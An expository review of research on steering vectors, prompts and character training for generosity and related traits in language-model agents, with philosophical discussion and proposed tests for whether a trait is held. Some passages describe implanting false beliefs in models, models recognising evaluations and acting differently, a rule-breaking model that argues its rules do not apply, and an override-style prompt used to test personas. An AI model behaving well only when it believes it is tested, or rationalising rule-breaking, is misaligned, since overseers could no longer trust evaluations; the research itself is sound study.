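Patching needs a matched run to copy from, so Zhang and colleagues built a steering vector to use under a neutral prompt. In each layer, they multiplied the direction of each System 1 and System 2 feature by the difference in its strength between the two prompts, then added up the results. Positive steering moved dictator gifts towards an even split, and negative steering moved them towards zero.

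The trust game is a better test because the model invested only 16.4% of its money without steering. It invested 43.2% when the vector was added at a strength of 1, and 2.8% when the vector was subtracted at the same strength. Steering also moved contributions in the expected direction in a public goods game. The model had only 20 dollars in the public goods game, so a push towards the answer "50" can't explain the increase.

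Zhang and colleagues tested whether the vector shifts numerical answers in general by applying it to three reasoning puzzles, such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost 12 dollars together and the bat costs 10 dollars more. The answers hardly changed, so the vector doesn't simply shift all numbers. But each puzzle has one correct answer, which a model may give with near certainty, while the size of a gift is a matter of judgement and probably easier to change. Dividing 100 dollars between a safe and a risky investment would be a closer comparison. Zhang and colleagues also steered the model in that task, but they used it to test a preference that might be related to altruism, not as a placebo.

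The ultimatum game results suggest that the vector has more to do with equal shares than with generosity. When the model was the responder, positive steering raised the smallest offer it would accept. A generous responder should accept less, because a rejection leaves the other player with nothing, but one who wants an even split should demand more.

Zhang and colleagues also steered the model in dictator games where each dollar given was worth 0.25 or 4 dollars to the recipient, and gifts rose in both. These increases alone don't distinguish generosity from a concern for equality. To do that, a researcher would have to compare the two steered games with each other.

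### A vector from moral dilemmas

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a vector for altruism from text instead of games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping coworkers, and Qwen 2.5-7B answered each one under five altruistic and five self-interested instructions. GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested answer scored below 50, then averaged the differences in activations at layer 20 of 28 to get the vector.

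In the dictator game, Qwen gave 15 dollars out of 100 without steering and 55 dollars at β = 3. It also offered more in the ultimatum game and cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma. Because the vector came from written answers to dilemmas, these results are better evidence that a direction carries over between tasks than those of Zhang and colleagues, who derived a direction from one game and tested it in similar games.

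Steering away from altruism worked badly. Gifts fell slightly as β decreased to −2, then rose again at lower values in both the dictator and the ultimatum game. The default gift of 15 dollars leaves little room for a decrease, which could explain the weak effect but not the reversal.

Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. In support, they found that Qwen's activations lay about as far along the altruism vector with no instruction as with self-interested instructions. The vector may therefore separate altruistic answers from all others. If so, subtracting it would not make the model more selfish.

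Another possible cause is that strong steering damages the model. At large values of β in either direction, Sun and Zhang saw reasoning that didn't match the final choice, grandiose language, and switches between English and Chinese. A model in that state may name a larger amount for no good reason. Negative steering did work in Zhang and colleagues' trust game, so the problem may be specific to Qwen or to how Sun and Zhang built their vector.

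### When words and choices come apart

Steering changed how Qwen explained its choices at least as much as it changed the choices. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at β = −3 and 0.02 times at β = 3, while "kind" rose from 0 to 1.1. In the apology game, the agent has cost the other player 100 dollars and can transfer up to 100 dollars as compensation. Between β = 0 and β = 5, the altruism rating of its answers tripled, but the amount it offered rose by only 50%.

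That comparison is rough, because a rating and a sum of money are on different scales, and an offer above 33 dollars can't triple when the limit is 100. A strength of 5 is also in the range where the answers deteriorate. Still, anyone who judged the agent by its explanations would have overestimated the change in what it gave.

The results for forgiveness are harder to attribute to scales, because words and choices moved in opposite directions. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector in the same way and tested it in games where the other player had behaved badly. In a trust game after a betrayal, steering towards forgiveness made the answers sound more forgiving but reduced the amount sent. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent small sums of around 30 dollars, while the unsteered model was more likely to sympathise with the other player and focus on the possible gains.

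This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a person can forgive someone and remain careful with money. The results of the punishment game are more troubling. In this game, the other player has taken 15 dollars too much from a shared pool, and the agent can pay 5 dollars to make that player lose 15. The model's choices also became less forgiving here as β rose and its language became warmer.

How Sun and Zhang built their vectors may explain much of this. They selected answers by how altruistic or forgiving the text sounded to GPT-4.1 mini, then averaged the activations over every token, though only a few tokens express a decision. Zhang and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers with a number, so their vector is closer to the choice. Sun and Zhang also warn that GPT-4.1 mini's biases could affect several steps, because it both rated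 the answers in the games and extracted the decisions from them.

In their third experiment, Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for expecting other people to be altruistic or forgiving, and asked the model to predict what the other player would do. These vectors shifted the predictions more than the vectors for the model's own behaviour did. In the trust game, a sender may invest more only because it expects more back, so a researcher could apply each kind of vector in turn to see which reproduces the increase to 43.2% that Zhang and colleagues found.

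### Control vectors from a currency trade

Cook and colleagues used the same technique, under the name "control vectors", on four models larger than the two above. They wrote pairs of prompts for their disguised dictator game, in which a currency trader may offer a buyer a discount. The prompts in each pair differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". They derived a vector from the differences in activations and applied it in the plain dictator game at different strengths, collecting about 100 answers at each.

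Pushing Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and OLMo 2 towards the "rational" prompts moved their offers towards zero, and pushing them towards the "fair" prompts moved their offers towards half. The vector had only a slight effect in the currency game itself. Cook and colleagues attribute this to the disguise, which so strongly encourages models to offer nothing that there is little for the vector to change.

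Gemma 3, which offers nothing by default, moved towards an even split only at extreme steering strengths. This is weak evidence that it has a usable direction for fairness, given what happened to Qwen at high β. But Gemma 3's offers changed readily with personas, so a failure to steer a model doesn't show that its generosity is fixed.

### Steering compared with prompting

Developers can prompt an agent to be generous, so steering is useful only if it does something prompts don't. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* that steering gives finer control, at least over risk-taking. Their agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a 50% chance of a prize that varied in size. Describing the agent as "barely risky" changed nothing, while describing it as "slightly risky" made it gamble for prizes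 as small as 20 to 25 tokens. Strengthening risk-related features inside the model gradually changed the prize size at which the agents began to gamble.

Steering with the weights of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the agent's choice from its activations, worked even better. Fan and colleagues could use these weights to set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens.

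The advantage was smaller for what Fan and colleagues call altruism. With six worked examples in the prompt, the smallest offer that agents accepted in an ultimatum game ranged from about 10 to 40 tokens, depending on how many of the examples showed someone accepting. But accepting a low offer is poor evidence of altruism, since a selfish responder would accept it too. Fan and colleagues count a lower minimum as more altruistic, whereas Zhang and colleagues' generous vector raised the minimum.

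The training data for the altruism probe add to the doubt. Fan and colleagues varied the size of the offer and labelled accepted offers "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism". Agents mostly accept large offers and reject small ones, so the probe may have learned partly to recognise large offers. The experiment is a good comparison of control methods, but it provides little evidence about giving.

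Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, compared prompts and vectors in a dictator game. Llama 3 8B chose between two ways of splitting money in 240 settings, five times each, and they estimated how strongly each of four traits influenced its choices. The table shows two of the traits, and higher numbers mean a stronger influence.

| Method | Social welfare | Dislike of unequal shares |
|---|---|---|
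| No intervention | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| Prompt that names the trait | 0.468 | 0.522 |
| Prompt that also explains how to decide | 0.781 | 0.798 |
| One vector at one layer | 0.387 | 0.388 |
| One vector for each of several parts of the model | 0.461 | 0.567 |
| Vectors chosen to suit each input | 0.527 | 0.561 |

All the vectors had a large effect, but none came close to matching a prompt that tells the model how to decide. Wang and colleagues treat that prompt as an artificial upper limit because it reveals the criterion. Their own method, in the last row, scored 0.059 higher on social welfare than the prompt that only names the trait, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.047, so the two are hard to tell apart.

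They chose a different vector for each input because the activations linked to a concept can form several clusters, in which case a single average vector reaches only some of them. They showed this for truthfulness. If it also holds for generosity, it could help explain why simply subtracting an altruism vector failed in Qwen.

Vectors may still be preferable when a researcher doesn't want the agent to act out its instructions. *Sparks of Rationality* compares prompts and vectors as ways to induce emotions in Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before answering. When a prompt assigned it fear, the model reasoned about how a fearful agent should choose and then refused every gamble. With a fear vector, its reasoning became fearful, but it still took the size of the payoffs into account. However, the vectors had smaller and less reliable effects.

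In the same experiments, steering the model towards sadness also increased its gifts in the dictator game, which is another reason to be careful about naming a vector after its effect. A test of a generosity vector therefore needs a control like the irrelevant-trait profile, such as a vector for tidiness applied at the same strength. The review *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) adds that some studies have found steering vectors of limited use, with harmful side effects and poor performance in new settings.

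### What steering can't show

These experiments are good evidence that some models contain an activation direction that can cause giving, because changing the activations while the prompt stays neutral changes the gift. The effect partly carries over from a dictator game to a trust game, from moral dilemmas to dividing money, and from a currency trade to a plain dictator game. It is less dependable when the fair choice differs from the generous one, or when a steered agent can sound kind without acting kindly.

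These results don't show that the unsteered model is generous. A vector for French would make a model write in French, but it wouldn't show that the model tends to do so unasked. The vectors above all came from contrasts that researchers created with instructions or labels, so they show what a model can represent and use when something activates it. In Sun and Zhang's data, Qwen's activations without instructions resembled those of a self-interested agent. Zhang and colleagues' patches explain part of the gap between two instructed versions of Llama, but they don't explain why Llama gives close to half by default.

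A more direct test would keep the prompt neutral and remove the generosity features. The case that generosity is a trait the model holds would be stronger if its default gift then fell, and if those features also tracked how much it gave across several games without any instruction.

The models tested are also a poor guide to current agents. Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the one experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model measured whether agents accept offers, not whether they give. None of the experiments steered a reasoning model towards generosity. An agent that writes pages of reasoning before it chooses has many more steps at which the effect of steering could fade or grow.

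Outside researchers can't repeat the work on the strongest commercial models, because steering requires access to a model's activations. They could repeat it on larger open-weight models, but they would have to rebuild each vector, since a direction found in one model has no meaning in another. Ma expects the size, and possibly the sign, of the effect to vary from model to model.

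## When a trait counts as held rather than specified

An agent that gives generously after its profile calls it generous has followed an instruction. That may be enough for a developer who controls the profile. But it is a poor basis for predicting what the agent will do when someone else edits the prompt, when a user asks it to keep the money, or when it is fifty steps into an unrelated task. Those predictions depend on whether the agent holds the trait. Philosophers and AI researchers dispute whether a language model can hold a trait, partly because they disagree about what a trait is, even in people.

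### Traits as patterns of choice

One answer is that a trait is just a reliable pattern of choice. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that calling glass brittle describes what it would do if something struck it, and that much of what people say about minds works the same way. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, applies this idea to personality. On this view, a person is extraverted if they match the stereotype of an extravert well enough, for example by enjoying parties, talking a lot and taking the lead in company, and nothing further inside them has to be true.

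Schwitzgebel supports the view with imagined cases that separate the pattern from the inner state. In one, a brain scan finds a stored sentence in Andi's head that means "giraffes are born six feet tall", but she guesses three feet when asked and is surprised when a zookeeper tells her the real figure. It would be odd to say that she had believed it all along. In another, aliens trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, list molybdenum at the higher price and daydream about returning home with a shipload of it. They value molybdenum more than gold, whatever their biology turns out to be. By the same reasoning, an agent that gave generously across every kind of situation would be generous, and no discovery about its activations could show otherwise.

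Daniel Dennett's closely related view, which he called the intentional stance, is that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them is a good way to predict what it does.

Schwitzgebel also separates capacities from tendencies. Someone can have the capacity to smooth over tensions in a marriage without any tendency to do so. Holding the trait of generosity requires a tendency, but most of the evidence on profiles and steering vectors shows a capacity, that a model can give generously when something pushes it to.

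The account fits language models imperfectly, since Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include feelings as well as behaviour, and a model may have no feelings. However, the account allows for partial matches. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel describes "in-between" cases, where it is not quite right either to say that a person believes something or to deny it. An agent that gives generously in some settings but not in others may be an in-between case of generosity.

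Other philosophers reject the account even for people, as Moore and Botterill (2023) do in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. A common complaint about such accounts is that a pattern cannot explain its own instances. If generosity is just the tendency to give, then "it gave because it is generous" explains very little. The complaint matters less for predicting the next gift than for predicting what happens after the prompt changes, when it helps to know what was producing the gifts.

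### Traits that belong to a role

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, accept that a model can produce the pattern but attribute it to a character. If a prompt describes a helpful assistant, a model trained to continue text will produce what such an assistant would plausibly say next. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which a person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model told to think of an object without naming it usually hasn't settled on one, and just gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up and regenerates the final reply several times, the model may name a different object each time.

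A researcher might tell an agent to decide privately how much of 100 dollars to give away and to reveal the amount ten messages later. If the agent's last reply is 30 dollars but regenerating it produces 60, the agent had not decided on an amount.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a dialogue agent is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice behind the characters it plays. On this view, an agent without a profile is also playing a role, the one its developer trained it to play. If so, the only answer to whether the model is really generous is a list of the characters it plays and how generous each one is.

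Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, a work in progress, show that researchers use the idea of role-play in several incompatible ways. According to the persona selection view, a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training makes it usually play one of them, the assistant. This view leaves open whether the model has goals of its own behind the characters. According to what Berger and Dung call the situational view, models play roles in some settings, especially obviously fictional ones, and act on their own goals in others. If this view is right, an agent could be playing a part in an allocation game with an invented stranger and imaginary money, because the game looks like fiction, and could behave differently with a real budget.

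Berger and Dung also discuss the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that if a model never drops a character and always does what the character would do, it no longer makes sense to say that it is only pretending. Chalmers calls this persistence "stickiness", and how much of it is needed remains an open question. A single gift cannot show whether a model is generous or only playing a generous character, because a good role-player would make the same gift. Observing the model in different scenes is more informative, since a role that depends on one scene should disappear when the scene changes.

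Whether a model is generous or only playing a generous character may hardly matter to the recipient, since fifty dollars is worth the same either way. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction starts to look moot once an agent can affect the world through tools such as email. It still matters to anyone who needs to predict whether the model will share again.

### Doubts about broad traits in people

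Philosophers such as Gilbert Harman and John Doris doubt that even people have broad traits like generosity. They point to experiments in which small features of a situation had large effects on behavior. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. Doris accepts that people have narrow traits, such as courage when sailing in rough weather with friends, but doubts that these add up to courage in general. The agents in earlier sections fit this description fairly well, since their giving changed with the wording of a game.

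Personality psychologists reply that traits show up in averages. Seymour Epstein found that people's behaviour on one day poorly predicts their behaviour on another, but averages over many days are much more stable. William Fleeson asked people to record how they were acting several times a day. Each person's behaviour varied widely, from quiet to talkative, but their averages stayed much the same from week to week.

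A standard formula shows why averaging helps so much. If behaviour in any two situations has a correlation of r, then the average over k situations and the average over k others have a correlation of:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

People's choices in different economic games correlate at about .40. The average of ten games would correlate with the average of another ten at 4/4.6, or .87. A strong trait can therefore exist even when two games correlate weakly, and a researcher who tests an agent in only two games could easily miss it.

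Averages can hide reversals, like those in the prisoner's dilemma, and they show how broad a pattern is but not where it comes from. For example, an agent with instructions in its profile to always give away most of what it has could be the most consistent giver in any sample.

*Lack of Attitude*, a book chapter comparing belief with character, treats descriptions of beliefs and character as idealisations that are still essential for understanding people. By that standard, "generous" is a useful description of an agent to the extent that it predicts what the agent does in new situations.

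### Seven tests

Although these positions disagree, what the agent does when its situation changes is relevant evidence under all of them. The tests below run from results that a prompt can easily produce to results that are hard to get from a prompt alone.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Compares gifts under a generous profile and under one with an irrelevant trait | The profile changes only what the agent says about itself |
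| No hint | Uses a profile that describes unrelated conduct, and tasks that it does not mention | The agent copies a phrase from its profile into its answer |
| Rewording and cost | Rewrites the profile and the task, then raises the amount the agent gives up | The agent reacts to one phrase, or gives only when giving is cheap |
| Persistence | Repeats the choice late in a long task, and again after deleting the profile | The agent needs the instruction in front of it |
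| Contrary request | Has someone with no authority over the money ask the agent to keep it | The agent follows whichever instruction came last |
| Agreement | Collects forecasts, reasons and choices in separate conversations | Unrelated habits produce the words and the gifts |
| Internal cause | Finds activations that track giving without any instruction, then removes them | The gifts in different tasks have unrelated causes |

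An agent can fail an early test and pass a later one, so this is not a ladder that it must climb in order.

The cost test needs some choices that a generous agent should refuse. For example, the recipient could always gain 30 units while the agent gives up 3, 10, 20 or 45. An agent that accepts at 10 but refuses at 20 values a unit for the recipient at between a third and two thirds of a unit for itself. One that accepts at 20 but refuses at 45 values it at more than two thirds. An agent that accepts even at 45 may just have a habit of saying yes. Varying the wording is just as important, because small changes to a personality description can have large and unpredictable effects on behaviour, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

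If a trait fails to persist, the agent will probably drift gradually back to its default. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) notes that characters built on one model share its default dispositions, and cites evidence that models drift back towards their usual assistant persona in long interactions. A researcher can measure the drift by comparing the gap between two profiles early and late in a task. Suppose an agent gives 45 with a generous profile and 20 with a tidy one at the start, but 30 and 22 after fifty steps (invented numbers). The gap has shrunk from 25 to 8, so 32% of the effect remains. This method works only in tasks where the agent shares little by default.

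A researcher who deletes the profile mid-conversation needs another control, because the agent's earlier gifts are still in the context and the model may continue the pattern. If gifts stay high without the profile but drop when the earlier choices are also removed, the agent was copying those choices.

The contrary request must come from someone the agent has no duty to obey. If the owner of the money tells the agent to keep it, a good agent should do so, and its obedience is little evidence of how generous it is. Schwitzgebel makes similar allowances for people, who can have a disposition but fail to show it when something else interferes.

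The reasons an agent gives for sharing are useful evidence because they may show where its generosity comes from. An agent that says "My profile describes me as generous, so I will give 60" comes close to admitting that someone specified the trait. The absence of such a statement is weaker evidence that the agent holds the trait, since it may follow its profile without mentioning it.

### Scoring a prompted agent

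The experiment by Saponara and colleagues is a good case for applying the tests. One of its agents has the equal chooser's SVO profile of 37 degrees and plays the zero-end centipede game.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Choices | Pass. It takes the money at the first turn 14% of the time, compared with 28% for the selfish chooser's profile. |
| No hint | Partial pass. The profile never mentions the game, but the prompt tells the agent to apply its preferences in other tasks. |
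| Rewording and cost | Partial pass. Results were similar when the model chose for itself and when it predicted a participant's choice, but the payoffs never changed. |
| Persistence | Fail once the profile is gone, because nothing in the model has changed. Untested in long tasks, since the researchers asked about each turn separately. |
| Contrary request | Untested |
| Agreement | Untested. The researchers used only the probabilities of the first token, with reasoning switched off. |
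| Internal cause | Untested. Four of the eight models were closed. |

The percentages pool all eight models, so any one model might do better or worse. Without a profile, the models' SVO scores were unstable, so the preference probably comes from the profile.

This agent applies a specified trait competently, even in a game its profile does not mention. The profile affects more than how the agent talks, but calling the agent generous would be misleading. A list of the tests it passed is more useful than a single verdict.

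### Training a character instead of prompting one

A developer can also train a trait into the model, so it needs no profile. Companies call this character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training* and used it to give three small models 11 personas, including a sarcastic one and a "loving" one.

The researchers first wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model then answered many prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, while the small model answered without it. Training pushed the small model towards the larger model's answers and away from its own. Finally, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on those too.

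To test how deep the change went, Maiya and colleagues told the models to stop role-playing, with instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play". A separate classifier then predicted the persona from the reply. Models that had their persona only in a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steered Llama and Gemma models kept their personas well, but steered Qwen models did so poorly. Trained models kept their personas best on average.

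In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, and the trained model continued after the request "Tell me more". On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier's scores were 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma, compared with 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 without the training on self-descriptions. Training a model on what it writes about itself seems to make the character harder to dislodge, although the researchers do not know exactly why.

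These tests come close to the contrary-request test, but they measure manner. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the personas all refused, each in its own voice. Maiya and colleagues themselves say the method changes manner more than content. An assistant trained to be loving could pass all of these tests and still divide 100 dollars exactly as it did before training.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested a trait that does concern resources. Their constitutions included statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", along with an exact degree of risk aversion:

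u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

Here u is the value of having x dollars. For a coin flip that pays 100 dollars or nothing, the average of e^(−0.01x) is 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 = 0.684, which gives it the same value as a guaranteed payment of about 38 dollars. An agent with this preference should choose a guaranteed 40 dollars over the coin flip, but choose the coin flip over a guaranteed 5 dollars. By this formula, an agent can err by being too cautious or not cautious enough.

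Dhoot and colleagues trained four models with between 9 and 31 billion parameters on open-ended decisions, but not on menus of options with stated probabilities. They then tested the models on such menus and on several variations. In one, the decision was part of a larger task. In another, the model had to use a tool, and in a third, it had to divide a budget freely.

For comparison, other models were trained directly on worked answers to menu questions. In the two Qwen models, the best constitution led to the right choice 90% and 95% of the time across four of the variations, compared with 46% to 57% with worked-answer training. Without the menu, the models trained on worked answers often followed their training template and put the whole budget on the gamble. In the two Gemma models, however, training on worked answers did at least as well as character training.

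The Qwen figures are somewhat flattering because they come from the best of 12 constitutions. The trait also had side effects. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model refused even gambles it should have accepted.

The same method would suit generosity. A constitution could include the statement "I count a unit for someone else as worth half a unit for me". An agent that held this trait would give up 10 units for someone else to get 30, but not for them to get 15, and a researcher could check both in tasks that never appeared in training. Dhoot and colleagues found that statements about what kind of agent the model is worked better than rules such as "whenever a decision touches my resources, I start by...". This suggests describing generosity as part of a character rather than listing occasions for giving.

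How far a trained trait spreads depends on the trait. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), flattery learned in one subject area carried over to others at nearly the same rate, while the spread of an unsafe persona depended on which layers the training changed.

Training also does not make a trait permanent. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a model to follow a constitution and then rewarded it for breaking the rules. Character training slowed some of the new learning but did not prevent it. Some of the original character survived, though an artificial preference that the constitution had added was often lost. The trained models also tended to argue that their rules did not cover the case, so a model can still endorse a trait in its stated reasons after it has stopped acting on it.

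### Tests of how deeply a model holds a belief

Researchers have more experience testing beliefs than traits. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used convincing system prompts, direct edits to the model's weights, or training on thousands of invented documents that treated the fact as true. They then tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, defended it under pressure, and represented it internally the way it represents real knowledge.

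Prompted models did well on related tasks. For example, a model told about the baking temperature would use it when writing code for a smart oven. But a prompted belief often collapsed when the researchers told the model to reason from first principles, or when another model argued against the belief for four turns. Beliefs instilled by training on documents mostly survived, except for blatant falsehoods such as a new law of gravity.

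The internal evidence was less clear. A standard probe, trained to separate true statements from false ones, classified many prompted falsehoods as true. A stricter probe, trained to find any difference between implanted and genuine facts, could detect most of the implanted ones. A search for an internal cause of generosity would face the same problem, since the result may depend on how strict the test is.

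Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied similar tests to models playing historical figures such as Darwin. With only a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its name, birthplace and era in character, but its internal representation of what is true barely changed. They also fine-tuned models on in-character answers and used the character training method of Maiya and colleagues.

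When a user questioned a claim that the historical person would have believed, the fine-tuned Llama stood by it 14% of the time and the character-trained one 62%. The fine-tuned model reasoned from such claims in 35% of follow-up questions and the character-trained one in 70%. The probe moved only slightly, by 0.05 in the fine-tuned model and 0.12 in the character-trained one, on a scale where 0 is the model's typical falsehood and 1 its typical truth. Both models still had the persona's system prompt during these tests, so the results show how firmly a model holds a character's beliefs while playing it, but don't show whether those beliefs remain without the prompt.

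The tests on related tasks transfer easily to generosity. A researcher can ask the agent to write a schedule for shared laboratory equipment instead of oven software, and check how much time it leaves for other teams. The debate test needs more care, because a true belief should survive any argument, but a generous agent may reasonably give less after learning that the recipient is rich. The opponent should therefore use only bad arguments, such as insisting that nobody else gives.

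Traits also lack an obvious standard of comparison. Slocum and colleagues could compare implanted facts with facts the model had learned in ordinary training, and they acknowledge not testing beliefs about values. For generosity, the nearest equivalent is a default disposition, such as a tendency to split money evenly. If arguments can change an added trait but not the default one, the added trait is shallower.

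### Every trait comes from somewhere

One objection is that the distinction between held and specified traits is empty, because something specifies every trait. People's traits come from genes and upbringing, and models' traits come from training. Han and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models rate themselves about half a standard deviation more agreeable than the same models before tuning. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants pick up traits from human characters in stories, especially characters they resemble. If a model's default persona already comes from other people's text, a trait added by a sentence in a prompt may seem no different in kind.

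The objection is right about origins, but prediction requires knowing what the trait depends on now. A grant officer gives away money because the job requires it, and someone raised by generous parents may give because of their upbringing. Both causes come from outside the person, but the officer stops giving the foundation's money on leaving the job, while the effects of upbringing last. A prompted agent is like the officer, since anyone with access to the prompt can end its generosity by deleting a line. A character-trained agent would need further training to lose the trait. Khursheed and colleagues found that this is possible but takes more work.

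A harder version of the objection comes from Chalmers, who argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity tied to one conversation's memory, not to the underlying model. If so, the profile is arguably part of the agent, and deleting it replaces the agent with a different one. The persistence test would then be unfair, like testing a person's generosity after erasing their memory.

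A developer who always sends the same profile can accept this and say that the agent is generous, but not that the model is generous or that a different product built on it will be.

It can also be hard to tell in practice whether a trait is held or specified. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to treat whatever fact appeared in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts from outside its training, the success rate rose from 9% to 86% after training on documents about 10,000 other facts. A model trained this way on traits would act as though the profile in its prompt were its own character, but would lose that character as soon as someone changed the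 text. It might pass most of the tests above and still fail the deletion test, so no single test should decide whether a trait counts as held.

### When the agent recognises the test

Models may behave well because they notice that someone is testing them. They often recognise personality questionnaires, and they cite published research when they play economic games. An agent that recognises a dictator game as a test of generosity may give because that looks like the right answer, and then behave differently with a real budget. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* describes a character that offered to step out of its role if the user's problem was real. That was sensible in an advice conversation, but an agent that dropped its role when real money was involved could be generous only while it thought the money was imaginary.

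Comparing profiles removes part of the problem of models recognising the test. If recognition raises every gift by ten dollars, the difference between a generous profile and a tidy one stays the same. But a model given a generous profile and an obvious sharing game may also infer that the researcher wants to see generosity, which would raise gifts only under that profile. The experiment would then measure how well the model guesses what the researcher wants.

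A better remedy is to disguise the choice as ordinary work, such as dividing laboratory time with a colleague. Dhoot and colleagues built versions that are good examples to follow, with the decision inside a larger task or behind a tool call.

Sutradhar and Roger discuss a more radical option, making the model believe it is not being evaluated. Their early attempts to do this with their own method did not help, because the small model they studied often acted as though it believed ordinary test scenarios anyway. Larger models may be harder to convince.

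Training can also spoil a test. When Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for not mentioning its prompt, its scores improved, but they warn that this made the scores harder to trust. A developer who rewards an agent for generous answers in dictator games would have the same problem, because a high giving rate in those games would partly reflect the training. The developer would need to test the agent on other allocation tasks it had never seen, and keep those tasks out of all later training.
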